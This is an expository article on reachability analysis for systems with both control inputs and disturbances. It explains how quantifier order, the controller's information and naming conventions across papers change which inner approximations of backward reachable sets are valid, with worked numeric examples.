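# Quantifier order in inner approximations of reachable sets under control and disturbance

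## Systems steered by a controller and pushed by a disturbance

Reachability analysis is the branch of control theory and formal verification that determines which states a dynamical system can reach, or from which states it can reach a given target. Engineers have applied it to power grids, robots, aircraft landing and self-driving cars, mostly to prove that a design never reaches a dangerous state. The systems considered here have two kinds of input, one set by a controller and one from outside sources such as wind, a bumpy road or another pilot. When both are present, the phrase "the states that can reach the target" has more than one meaning, and this ambiguity causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

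### States, signals and trajectories

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that holds everything about its present that matters for its future. It changes according to a differential equation

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)),

where x′ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control input and d is the disturbance. The controller chooses u(t) from a bounded set U. It does not choose d(t), and the engineer knows only that d(t) lies in a bounded set D. (Some authors write w or v for d.)

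Suppose a small delivery drone flies along a straight street, and its state is its position x in metres. The motors give it a velocity u through the air between −2 and 2 metres per second, and the wind adds a velocity d between −1 and 1. So x′ = u + d, with U = [−2, 2] and D = [−1, 1]. Most vehicles need more coordinates. Dantam and Pouly (2020), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, use a car with a booster at each end. The boosters act on the acceleration, so the state must include both position and velocity. The running example of Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, is a vehicle in the plane. The controller turns the vehicle while a bounded disturbance pushes it sideways or along its heading.

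A signal is a whole history of inputs over time, usually written u(·) for the control and d(·) for the disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) allows every measurable signal, including those with sudden jumps. It also assumes that U and D are closed and bounded, and that f is bounded, continuous and does not change too sharply between nearby states. Under these assumptions, an initial state x₀, a control signal and a disturbance signal together determine exactly one trajectory, ξ(t; x₀, u(·), d(·)). The drone's position at any time is its starting position plus the accumulated airspeed and the accumulated wind. If it starts at 0 and flies at 2 into a steady headwind of 1, it is at position t after t seconds.

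Digital controllers act at intervals, and for them the discrete-time form is more natural:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ).

With a time step of one second, the drone obeys xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + dₖ. Goubault and Putot treat control and disturbance as constant over short intervals, so each signal becomes a finite list of numbers. They note that quantifying over functions directly would be much more complicated.

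The simplification is harmless for the drone, because the wind over one second shifts it by the wind's average, which also lies between −1 and 1. For the car it is not harmless. Suppose an outside push between −1 and 1 metres per second squared acts on the car for one second. A constant push d changes the velocity by d and the position by d/2, so if it leaves the velocity unchanged, it leaves the position unchanged too. But a push of +1 for half a second followed by −1 for the other half leaves the velocity unchanged and moves the car a quarter of a metre further than it would have gone with no push. A model with constant pushes leaves out this motion, so a guarantee proved for that model does not cover it.

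### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains the states a system reaches from a given set of initial states. If the drone starts somewhere in [0, 1] and airspeed and wind can each take any allowed value, then after one second it can be anywhere in [−3, 4]. If an unsafe region lies wholly outside that interval, no allowed combination of airspeed and wind puts the drone there at that moment.

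The backward reachable set consists of the initial states that lead to a given target set. Suppose the target is the interval [4, 6], the time is two seconds, and the air is calm. The drone can shift itself by up to 4 metres either way, so the backward set is [0, 10]. For a system with no inputs, x′ = f(x), one can get the backward set by reversing time, x′ = −f(x), and computing the forward set of the target. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, describe the same equivalence for systems with a control input and no disturbance.

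When wind is included again, the backward set may no longer be [0, 10]. From position 0 at full speed, the drone reaches the target if the wind averages zero or blows from behind, but misses it in any headwind. Whether 0 belongs in the backward set therefore depends on how the definition treats the wind.

A definition must also specify when the target is reached. A time-point set holds the states that reach the target at one given time, and a tube holds the states that reach it at some time within an interval. Suppose the drone can only fly forward at 2 metres per second, again in calm air, and must now stay out of the stretch [4, 6]. The states from which it is inside the stretch at exactly four seconds are [−4, −2]. A drone that starts at −1 is not in this set, because it is at 7 after four seconds, but it spends one second inside the forbidden stretch on the way. The backward tube over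 the four seconds is [−4, 6], which contains −1. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues recommend tubes for safety questions, which concern whether the system ever enters the unsafe states within the horizon.

The two drone examples also differ in what the target is for. If the target is a goal, the backward set contains the states from which the control can bring the system into the target. If the target is an unsafe region, the set contains the states from which the control cannot keep the system out. Bansal and colleagues give an example of an unsafe target with two aircraft. The target consists of all configurations in which the planes are within the five miles of horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires, and the second plane's steering is the disturbance. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) switches from one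 kind of target to the other by reversing the roles of control and disturbance.

### Inner and outer approximation

An inner approximation of a set is a computed set that lies inside it, and an outer approximation is one that contains it. If the exact set is [0, 10], then [1, 9] is an inner approximation, [−1, 11] is an outer one, and [1, 11] is neither. The empty set is an inner approximation of every set, so the difficulty is in computing one that fills most of the exact set.

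Whether to compute an inner or an outer approximation depends on the use. Wetzlinger and Althoff require an inner approximation when the target is a goal, because the control must be able to reach the goal from every state in the computed set. They require an outer approximation when the target is unsafe, because a dangerous state missing from the computed set would be mistaken for a safe one. The complement of an outer approximation of the dangerous states is an inner approximation of the safe ones. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) point out that outer approximations serve to prove safety in forward analysis and inner ones to disprove it. If the inner set touches the unsafe region, some allowed behaviour reaches that region.

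Approximations are needed because exact reachable sets can be computed only "in rare special cases", according to Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues. For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, a formula gives the state at time t under one control signal, but a reachable set includes the states reached under all of them. Dantam and Pouly give the example of a two-dimensional system whose coordinates decay at rates 1 and √2. The equation for the boundary of its reachable set has a variable raised to the power √2, which puts it beyond ordinary polynomial algebra. For polynomial systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given point reaches a given target set. Even for linear systems with bounded controls, Dantam and Pouly describe the question of whether one point reaches another as open.

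In discrete time, Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* that point-to-point reachability is undecidable when U is a finite union of affine subspaces (shifted lines, planes and so on). When U is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a convex polygon, they showed that reachability is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem, which has been open since the 1970s. The Positivity Problem is to decide whether every term is positive in a given integer sequence where each term is a fixed linear combination of the terms before it.

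These hardness results are about reaching a state with no limit on time. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of steps, the discrete linear question reduces to a linear program, which computers solve routinely. In practice, the obstacle is more often the amount of computation. The Hamilton-Jacobi method that Bansal and colleagues review handles general nonlinear systems with both control and disturbance by solving a partial differential equation on a grid over the state space. With a hundred grid points per coordinate, a system with two coordinates needs ten thousand points and one with six needs a trillion. However, *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) gives a procedure that propagates sets exactly through polynomial systems, and demonstrates it on an example where the established toolbox CORA returns an outer approximation.

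### Adding and subtracting sets

Computations of reachable sets rely heavily on two set operations. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B is the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. The Minkowski difference A ⊖ B is the set of all points x such that x + b is in A for every b in B. *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, an online introduction, calls them the geometric sum and geometric difference.

Suppose the drone is to land on a strip that covers [−2, 2], and the wind carries it up to one metre from wherever it aims. If it may aim anywhere on the strip, it can land anywhere in

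[−2, 2] ⊕ [−1, 1] = [−3, 3].

If it has to land on the strip whatever the wind does, the aiming points that work are

[−2, 2] ⊖ [−1, 1] = [−1, 1].

From an aiming point of 1.5, a wind shift of 1 would put the drone at 2.5, off the strip. The operation ⊖ does not give the set of all differences a − b, which would be [−3, 3] again. If the strip covers only [−1, 1] and the wind can shift the drone by up to 2, ⊖ gives the empty set, and no aiming point guarantees that the drone ends up on the strip.

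The inclusion (A ⊖ B) ⊕ B ⊆ A always holds, but the two sets are not always equal. They are equal for intervals whenever A ⊖ B is non-empty. In the plane, (A ⊖ B) ⊕ B can be smaller than A. For example, subtracting a disc from a larger square and then adding it back rounds the square's corners. The order in which a computation adds and subtracts sets can therefore change its result.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

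Definitions of reachable sets rely on two symbols from logic, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". When both occur in a sentence their order matters, because a later choice may depend on an earlier one. Compare

∀y ∈ [−1, 1] ∃x ∈ [−1, 1]: x + y = 0

with

∃x ∈ [−1, 1] ∀y ∈ [−1, 1]: x + y = 0.

The first is true, since for any y the choice x = −y works. The second is false because y = 1 requires x = −1 and y = 0 requires x = 0, so no single x works for both. If x is the drone's own shift over some short time and y is the shift from the wind, then in the first sentence the drone can fit its shift to the wind, while in the second it must use one shift for all winds. Which sentence describes a controller therefore depends on what it can know about the disturbance when it acts.

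The second sentence always implies the first, since an x that serves every y serves each of them. Whether the second is true also depends on how close to zero x + y must be. If x + y need only lie within 1 of zero, then x = 0 serves every y and both sentences are true; with any smaller tolerance, the second is false. In *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026) similarly describe requiring one control to bring a dynamical system to one exact state under every disturbance as "obviously too strict a requirement in general". They therefore relax the requirement, for instance by letting the arrival time vary or by aiming at a region.

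Mistakes about quantifier order become serious when other components rely on the computed set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such component, the shield, for agents that learn by trial and reward. A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those that could lead to harm. To identify those actions, it relies on a verified safe set, a set of states from which, according to a proof, the available control can keep the system out of the unsafe region. If that set contains even one state from which the control cannot do so, the shield may let the agent enter that state.

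The safe set must be an inner approximation of an exact set, but a system with both a control input and a disturbance has several exact sets, one for each combination of quantifier order and treatment of time. A computed set can lie inside one of them but not another, so we need to know which one to approximate from the inside.

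## States that reach the target for some disturbance and for every disturbance

A backward time-point set contains the initial states x₀ for which the state at time t, ξ(t; x₀, u(·), d(·)), lies in the target set T. The quantifiers specify the control signals u(·) and disturbance signals d(·) for which this must hold. Each signal takes ∀ or ∃, and either signal can come first, which makes eight combinations. The order does not matter when both quantifiers are the same, so there are six different sets.

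### The six sets and their inclusions

The quantifiers range over whole signals. If ∃u comes first, a single control signal for the entire time from 0 to t has to serve for everything that follows. Wetzlinger and Althoff define the set with ∃u before ∀d as

{x₀ : ∃u(·) ∀d(·): ξ(t; x₀, u(·), d(·)) ∈ T}.

The other five differ from it only in the quantifiers. An initial state x₀ belongs to the set

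- ∃u∃d if some control signal and some disturbance signal together bring the system into T;
- ∀d∃u if every disturbance signal has a control signal that brings the system into T, possibly a different one for each disturbance;
- ∃u∀d if one control signal brings the system into T under every disturbance signal;
- ∀u∃d if every control signal has a disturbance signal that brings the system into T, possibly a different one for each control;
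- ∃d∀u if one disturbance signal brings the system into T under every control signal;
- ∀u∀d if the system ends in T whatever the two signals are.

The sets with ∃u suit questions about a goal, and the sets with ∀u suit questions about an unsafe region.

Two of the inclusions between these sets concern order alone. A control signal that works for every disturbance signal works for each of them, so ∃u∀d lies in ∀d∃u. With the letters exchanged, ∃d∀u lies in ∀u∃d. Replacing a ∀ by an ∃ can only make a set larger, since at least one signal of each kind exists. Together these facts give two chains:

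∀u∀d ⊆ ∃u∀d ⊆ ∀d∃u ⊆ ∃u∃d,

∀u∀d ⊆ ∃d∀u ⊆ ∀u∃d ⊆ ∃u∃d.

An inner approximation of one set is therefore also an inner approximation of every set to its right in the same chain, but not necessarily of the sets to its left.

The six sets also form pairs under complementation. A state is outside the ∀u∃d set of T exactly when some control signal keeps the final state outside T under every disturbance signal, so the complement of the ∀u∃d set of T is the ∃u∀d set of the complement of T. Likewise, ∀d∃u pairs with ∃d∀u, and ∃u∃d with ∀u∀d. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, treats swapping all existential for universal quantifiers as trivial for this reason.

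### A worked example on the line

The drone's equation x′ = u + d is enough to tell the six sets apart. Let |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, let the time be 2, and let the target be |x(2)| ≤ r. Write a for the total shift from the control over the two seconds and b for the total shift from the disturbance. Then

x(2) = x₀ + a + b, with a in [−2, 2] and b in [−1, 1].

As before, constant signals produce every possible shift, so quantifying over signals is the same here as quantifying over two numbers.

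For ∃u∃d, both shifts can point towards the target and together cover a distance of 3, so the condition is |x₀| ≤ r + 3.

For ∀d∃u, the disturbance shift b is fixed first, and the control must then bring x₀ + b into [−r, r]. This is possible exactly when |x₀ + b| ≤ r + 2. The worst b adds 1 to the distance from zero, so the condition for every b is |x₀| + 1 ≤ r + 2, or |x₀| ≤ r + 1.

For ∃u∀d, the control shift a is chosen first, and the worst disturbance shift b then adds 1 to the distance of x₀ + a from zero. The condition is therefore |x₀ + a| + 1 ≤ r for some a. No a satisfies it if r < 1. If r ≥ 1, x₀ + a must lie in [−(r − 1), r − 1], which the control can achieve from any x₀ with |x₀| ≤ (r − 1) + 2 = r + 1.

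For ∀u∃d, the disturbance can offset up to 1 of any control shift a, so |x₀ + a| ≤ r + 1 must hold for every a. The worst a adds 2 to |x₀|, so the condition becomes |x₀| ≤ r − 1.

For ∃d∀u, some b must satisfy |x₀ + b| + 2 ≤ r. This requires r ≥ 2, in which case the condition on x₀ is |x₀| ≤ (r − 2) + 1 = r − 1.

For ∀u∀d, the two shifts can both point away from the target, so |x₀| + 3 ≤ r.

The sets are intervals around zero with these half-widths:

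| Set | Half-width | Non-empty if | r = 3.5 | r = 1.5 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃u∃d | r + 3 | always | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| ∀d∃u | r + 1 | always | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| ∃u∀d | r + 1 | r ≥ 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | empty |
| ∀u∃d | r − 1 | r ≥ 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | empty |
| ∃d∀u | r − 1 | r ≥ 2 | 2.5 | empty | empty |
| ∀u∀d | r − 3 | r ≥ 3 | 0.5 | empty | empty |

Minkowski sums and differences give the same results with less case work. Let Z_u = [−2, 2] and Z_d = [−1, 1] be the sets of possible shifts. Start from T and go through the quantifiers from the innermost outwards. For each ∃, add the shifts of that signal, and for each ∀, subtract them with ⊖. Thus

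∀d∃u = (T ⊕ Z_u) ⊖ Z_d,

∃u∀d = (T ⊖ Z_d) ⊕ Z_u.

With r = 0.4 the upper line gives [−2.4, 2.4] ⊖ [−1, 1] = [−1.4, 1.4]. In the lower line, T ⊖ Z_d is already empty, because the target is only 0.8 wide and the disturbance can move the state across an interval of width 2. Adding Z_u afterwards does not help. (In general the added sets carry a minus sign, which disappears here because both intervals are symmetric about zero.)

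Wetzlinger and Althoff prove the corresponding formulas for ∃u∀d and ∀u∃d in any linear system, where a matrix exponential also maps the result back in time. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* gives the formulas for ∀d∃u and ∃u∀d, but its derivation of the inclusion between them uses the false equation (P ⊖ Q) ⊕ R = (P ⊕ R) ⊖ (Q ⊕ R). For P = [−3, 3] and Q = R = [−1, 1], the left side is [−3, 3] and the right side is [−2, 2]. The inclusion is still true because it follows from the order of the quantifiers alone.

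### Why a wide target hides the order

For r = 3.5, the ∀d∃u and ∃u∀d sets are the same interval. For r = 0.4, the ∀d∃u set has half-width 1.4 and the ∃u∀d set is empty. The tolerance r causes this difference, as it did for the two earlier sentences about x + y. From x₀ = 0, a single control shift can reach the target for every disturbance shift only if r ≥ 1. With r = 0.4, a disturbance shift of 1 requires a control shift in [−1.4, −0.6] and a disturbance shift of −1 requires one in [0.6, 1.4], so no control shift works for both.

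So the order matters when the target is narrower than the spread of final states the ∀ signal can cause. That spread is 2 for ∃u∀d, where the disturbance causes it, and 4 for ∃d∀u, where the control does. With r = 1.5 the target is 3 wide, between the two spreads. The ∃u∀d set then equals the ∀d∃u set, but the ∃d∀u set is empty and the ∀u∃d set is not.

A program that is meant to compute ∃u∀d for this system but computes ∀d∃u will therefore give the right answer on every test with r ≥ 1.

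In more than one dimension, the two quantifier orders can give sets that differ near the corners, even when the target is wide and both sets are large. Let a point move in the plane by x′ = u + d, again for two seconds, where u and d are now vectors of length at most 1 and 0.5, and let the target be the square [−3, 3] × [−3, 3]. The control can shift the point by up to 2 in any direction, and the disturbance can shift it by up to 1. For ∃u∀d, the control must be chosen to steer the point into the smaller square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], so that the disturbance cannot push it out over any side. From the initial state (3.5, 3.5), the nearest point of that smaller square is the corner (2, 2), about 2.12 away, which is slightly too far. If the disturbance is known in advance, the control can reach the target from the same state, because even a push of 1 straight outwards along the diagonal leaves the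 point only about 1.71 from the target.

The quantifier order may matter in only one part of a system. Suppose one coordinate has the equation from the example on the line, with a target of half-width 3.5, and a second, independent coordinate has the same equation with a target of half-width 0.4. Then the ∀d∃u set is a rectangle with half-widths 4.5 and 1.4, and the ∃u∀d set is empty because one control signal must keep both coordinates in their targets.

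Sets from different chains also need not contain one another. On the line, ∃u∀d is larger than ∀u∃d because the control is stronger than the disturbance. The line example for r = 3.5 can be extended with a second coordinate that has the same target but exchanges the two bounds, which makes the disturbance stronger there. The ∃u∀d set is then a rectangle with half-widths 4.5 and 2.5 in the first and second coordinates, and the ∀u∃d set is a rectangle with half-widths 2.5 and 4.5, so neither contains the other.

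### What a cooperative disturbance allows

The largest of the six sets, ∃u∃d, contains the states from which the system can reach the target if the disturbance helps. Take r = 3.5 and x₀ = 6, which is inside the half-width of 6.5. Full control towards the target brings the state to 4. To finish at 3.5 or less, the system needs a disturbance shift of at least 0.5 in the same direction, which is half the maximum. With no disturbance it misses, so a controller that starts from 6 because the target is "reachable" from there depends on a favorable disturbance.

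One can easily compute the ∃u∃d set by accident, because many algorithms for inner approximations accept a single set of inputs. Given the combined input w = u + d with |w| ≤ 1.5, such an algorithm returns the interval with half-width r + 3. For r = 3.5, [−5, 5] is a valid inner approximation of that interval. But from 5, no control signal reaches the target against the worst disturbance, even if the disturbance is known in advance.

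The set can be used to prove that a system avoids the target T, because from any state outside it, no pair of control and disturbance signals leads into T at that time. Mitchell proves that a system is safe over a given horizon for all possible inputs exactly when no initial state lies in such a purely existential backward set for any time up to the horizon. Proving safety this way requires the whole set or an outer approximation of it, because an inner approximation may omit states that can reach T.

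The next smaller set, ∀d∃u, gives a conditional guarantee. For r = 0.4 and x₀ = 1, the control can reach the target against every disturbance, provided the controller learns the entire disturbance signal before choosing. The set ∃u∀d requires no such knowledge, but it gives no guarantee for r = 0.4. Real controllers usually measure the state as they go, which puts them between these two cases. For linear systems in which the control has both a limit at each moment and a limited total budget, Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, prove that the set of states from which feedback reaches the target contains ∃u∀d and lies inside ∀d∃u.

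### Conflicting names

These sets have short names in the literature, but different authors use the same name for different sets. Wetzlinger and Althoff list several of these conflicts in a footnote, but not all of them.

"Maximal" and "minimal" are the most common pair of names. Mitchell introduces them for systems with a single input, where they refer to the size of the set. The maximal set contains the states from which some input reaches the target (∃u), and the minimal set contains only those from which every input does (∀u). With a second input, size is no longer a clear guide. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, use "maximal" when all inputs carry ∃ and "minimal" when all carry ∀. Wetzlinger and Althoff use "maximal" for reaching a goal (∃u∀d) and "minimal" for reaching an unsafe target (∀u∃d). In the example with r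 = 3.5, the maximal set therefore has half-width 6.5 under Goubault and Putot's definition and 4.5 under Wetzlinger and Althoff's, while the minimal set has half-width 0.5 and 2.5, respectively.

Mitchell also gives a minimal tube for two competing inputs, with the order ∃d∀u. He adds that some problems may require the opposite order, and that the order depends on what each player knows about the other's choice.

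"Maxmin" and "minmax" are worse, because two conventions give them opposite meanings. In *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, they refer to the distance between the final state and the target, which the disturbance maximises and the control minimises. "Maxmin" therefore means that the disturbance comes first, and the set is ∀d∃u, while "minmax" is ∃u∀d. For x₀ = 0 and r = 0.4, the maxmin distance is 0, since the control can cancel any shift from the disturbance. The minmax distance is 0.6, since the best control chosen in advance is a = 0, and the disturbance then moves the state to 1. Daryin and Kurzhanski follow the same convention.

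According to the footnote in Wetzlinger and Althoff, a 2011 paper by Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya on discrete-time systems instead uses "min" for ∀ and "max" for ∃, so "minmax" means ∀d∃u and "maxmin" means ∃u∀d. Someone who takes the interval [−1.4, 1.4] from a maxmin computation in the distance convention and reads it in the 2011 convention will conclude that each of those states has a single control signal that works for every disturbance, when for r = 0.4 none of them does.

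Names made of quantifiers look safer, and that is why Wetzlinger and Althoff adopt "AE" for ∀∃ and "EA" for ∃∀. In their paper the control always comes first, so AE is ∀u∃d. Goubault and Putot also write AE, but their A marks the disturbance and their E the control, which gives ∀d∃u. They remark that this order is backwards compared with the classical one. For r = 0.4 the AE set in one paper is empty and in the other it has half-width 1.4. (Theirs is a forward set, with the initial state as a further ∃ at the end. The example is symmetric in time, so the numbers carry over.)

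Goubault and Putot illustrate AE with the product z = x·y, where the disturbance x lies in [3, 5] and the control y in [1, 3]. The products fill [3, 15]. The values of z that can be reached for every x, with y chosen to suit x, are those in [5, 9], since z has to lie between x and 3x both for x = 3 and for x = 5. With the order reversed, one y would have to work for every x, and no z qualifies because a fixed y gives different products for different x. In another of their examples, the gains of a car's position controller are each known only to within 0.05, and they treat one gain as the control and the other as a disturbance. Which signal gets A and which gets E therefore depends on how the problem is set up, and a name that omits this assignment is incomplete.

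The table includes one more work from the footnote, a 2018 review of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability by Chen and Tomlin. Its definitions use a disturbance strategy δ, a rule by which the disturbance responds to the control, whereas the other works use a disturbance signal.

| Name | Where | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| maximal | Mitchell, one input | ∃u |
| maximal | Goubault and Putot, forward | ∃u∃d |
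| maximal | Wetzlinger and Althoff | ∃u∀d |
| maximal | Chen and Tomlin | ∀δ∃u |
| minimal | Mitchell, one input | ∀u |
| minimal | Mitchell, two inputs, tube | ∃d∀u |
| minimal | Goubault and Putot, forward | ∀u∀d |
| minimal | Wetzlinger and Althoff | ∀u∃d |
| minimal | Chen and Tomlin | ∃δ∀u |
| maxmin | *Basics of Reachability Analysis*; Daryin and Kurzhanski | ∀d∃u |
| maxmin | Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya | ∃u∀d |
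| minmax | *Basics of Reachability Analysis*; Daryin and Kurzhanski | ∃u∀d |
| minmax | Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya | ∀d∃u |
| AE | Wetzlinger and Althoff | ∀u∃d |
| AE, robust | Goubault and Putot, forward | ∀d∃u |
| EA | Wetzlinger and Althoff | ∃u∀d |

The rows with δ may describe different sets from ∀d∃u and ∃d∀u, despite the similar notation, because a strategy δ can react to the control while the system runs and a signal d cannot. With ∀δ∃u, the controller therefore faces a disturbance that responds to each move, even though the disturbance is quantified first.

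## What the controller knows about the disturbance when it acts

With ∀d∃u, the controller has to know the whole disturbance signal in advance, which control theorists call anticipative control. With ∃u∀d, it fixes its entire signal at the start and never measures the state again, which is open-loop control. Feedback control, in which the controller continually measures the state and reacts, fits neither definition. Defining its reachable set requires specifying what the controller has observed each time it acts.

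### Two steps and four controllers

In discrete time there are only finitely many moments at which the controller acts, so one can write them all out. Take two steps of

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + dₖ, with |uₖ| ≤ 1 and |dₖ| ≤ 1,

and let the target be |x₂| ≤ 0.5. Over the two steps, control and disturbance can each shift the state by up to 2 in total.

An anticipative controller knows d₀ and d₁ before it starts. It can bring x₀ + d₀ + d₁ into the target if that sum lies within 2.5 of zero. The worst disturbance adds 2 to |x₀|, so the anticipative set is |x₀| ≤ 0.5. An open-loop controller chooses u₀ and u₁ in advance, without knowing the disturbance. The final state can then fall anywhere in an interval of width 4, and the target has width 1, so the open-loop set is empty.

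For a feedback controller, the answer depends on whether the controller or the disturbance acts first in each step. Suppose the controller measures x₁ and chooses u₁ before d₁ acts. Even if the controller brings x₁ + u₁ to zero, d₁ then moves the state to 1 or −1, outside the target, so the set is empty. If the controller can instead measure each dₖ before choosing uₖ, it can set uₖ = −dₖ in both steps. The state then stays at x₀, and every x₀ with |x₀| ≤ 0.5 works. This set equals the anticipative one.

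The table gives the half-widths for this target and two wider ones, |x₂| ≤ r.

| The controller knows | Order of choices | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole disturbance in advance | ∀d₀∀d₁∃u₀∃u₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| the state and the current disturbance | ∀d₀∃u₀∀d₁∃u₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| the state | ∃u₀∀d₀∃u₁∀d₁ | empty | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| only the initial state | ∃u₀∃u₁∀d₀∀d₁ | empty | empty | 2.5 |

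With r = 1.5, a controller that measures only the state must bring x₁ + u₁ within 0.5 of zero, which it can do from any |x₁| ≤ 1.5. The open-loop controller fails because two uncorrected disturbances can add up to 2.

The upper two rows agree here, but a controller that knows future disturbances can sometimes do better than one that knows only the current disturbance. Suppose the control acts only in the first step, with |u₀| ≤ 2, and the disturbance only in the second, with |d₁| ≤ 1, so x₂ = x₀ + u₀ + d₁. For r = 0.5, an anticipative controller can choose u₀ to offset d₁ in advance and succeeds from every |x₀| ≤ 1.5. A controller that sees each disturbance only when it occurs can no longer act when d₁ occurs, so its set is empty.

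Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, gave a general procedure for the case in which the controller knows only the state. They describe the problem as a game between a Controller and an adversary called Nature. Nature picks x₀, the Controller picks u₀, Nature picks the disturbance, and so on, each knowing all earlier moves. The procedure works backwards from the target. It first removes every point from which some disturbance would leave the target, then collects all states from which some control value leads into what remains. These states form the target for the step before. With r = 1.5, the target [−1.5, 1.5] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] and then grows back to [−1.5, 1.5], and the same happens one step earlier. With r = 0.5, nothing remains after the first removal. They prove that the procedure is exact, meaning that the Controller can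 always reach the target from inside the computed sets and Nature can always prevent this from outside them.

Bertsekas and Rhodes also apply the procedure to a pursuit, in which an evader tries to stay in a given set and a pursuer tries to force it out. The evader is sure to escape if it can do so even when it moves first in each step. The pursuer is sure of a capture if it can force one even when it moves first. Between these two regions there is generally a third where neither outcome is certain. In the two-step example, if the evader is the control and must end in |x₂| ≤ 0.5, there is no x₀ from which it is sure to escape, and the pursuer is sure of a capture when |x₀| > 0.5. For |x₀| ≤ 0.5, whoever moves second in each step wins. Bertsekas and Rhodes conclude that one cannot in general swap "∃u" and "∀w" (their letter for the disturbance).

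A discrete-time model has to state whether the controller or the disturbance acts first within a step. The right order depends on the hardware. A controller acts first if it sets its motors and holds them for a tenth of a second while gusts come and go. It acts second only if it can measure the disturbance itself and respond within the same step. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) describe the same rule in terms of quantifiers. The input quantified first can depend on the current state, while the input quantified second can also depend on the first input. Because they want a conservative estimate of the safe states, they would quantify the disturbance second in discrete time.

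### Corrections between the start and the end

In continuous time, one can let the controller observe the state at a few chosen instants. Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2002) study this approach for linear systems in *Reachability under uncertainty* and call the observations corrections. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* gives the construction for general systems. The k corrections divide the time interval into k + 1 subintervals. One computes the set for the last subinterval, uses it as the target for the one before, and continues back to the start.

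In the maxmin version, the controller learns at each correction the current state and the disturbance up to the next correction. In the minmax version, it learns only the current state, then commits to a control signal until the next correction. With no corrections, the two versions give the earlier ∀d∃u and ∃u∀d sets, respectively.

Without a disturbance, splitting the time interval does not change the reachable set. The states from which the drone can reach its target in two seconds are exactly those from which it can reach, in one second, a state one second away from the target. Most algorithms that compute reachable sets step by step depend on this semigroup property. With a disturbance, neither ∀d∃u nor ∃u∀d has it. Splitting a maxmin computation can shrink the set, because the controller no longer knows the disturbance beyond the next correction. In the example where the control acts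 only in the first step, the maxmin set has half-width 1.5 when computed in one stage and is empty when computed in two. Splitting a minmax computation can enlarge the set, because the controller gets an extra measurement.

Adding corrections to those already there therefore produces a nested chain:

minmax₀ ⊆ minmax₁ ⊆ … ⊆ minmaxₖ ⊆ maxminₖ ⊆ … ⊆ maxmin₁ ⊆ maxmin₀,

where the subscript is the number of corrections.

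In the previous section's example, x′ = u + d with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.5, a duration of two seconds and r = 0.4, a few corrections can make the minmax and maxmin sets equal. Without corrections, the minmax set is empty. The maxmin set has half-width 1.4 with or without corrections. Over a stretch of length h, the control can shift the state by up to h and the disturbance by up to 0.5h, so the maxmin half-width grows by 0.5h however the interval is divided.

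With one correction at the midpoint, the disturbance can still move the state by 0.5 in the last second, so the set remains empty. From x₀ = 0, the smallest distance to the target that the controller can guarantee falls from 0.6 to 0.1. With two equally spaced corrections, each stretch lasts two thirds of a second, and the disturbance can shift the state by only a third during it. Going backwards, the half-width becomes 0.4 − 0.33 + 0.67 ≈ 0.73, then about 1.07, then 1.4. The minmax and maxmin sets are now equal, so more corrections cannot improve the guarantee.

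The timing of the corrections matters more than their number. A single correction between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds also gives a half-width of 1.4. The last stretch is then at most 0.8 seconds long, so the disturbance can move the state by at most 0.4 in that time, and the set at the time of the correction is wide enough to absorb the disturbance from the longer first stretch. Two corrections at 0.5 and 1 second leave the set empty, because the last stretch is still a full second.

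According to Kurzhanski and Varaiya, as the number of corrections grows without limit, both versions lead to reachability under feedback control that does not anticipate the disturbance. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* defines the closed-loop sets as these limits, which again have the semigroup property. The convergence from below needs a condition. Daryin and Kurzhanski prove for their linear systems with convex targets that the minmax and maxmin sets both converge to the feedback set if the sets in the computation always contain a ball of some positive radius. The line example shows why. If r = 0, the target is a single point, and the disturbance can push the state off it during the last stretch, however short. Every minmax set is therefore empty, while every maxmin set has half-width 1. An ideal feedback controller that reacts without delay can reach the point from anywhere in that interval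 and hold the state there, but a controller that measures at intervals, even very short ones, can only get close.

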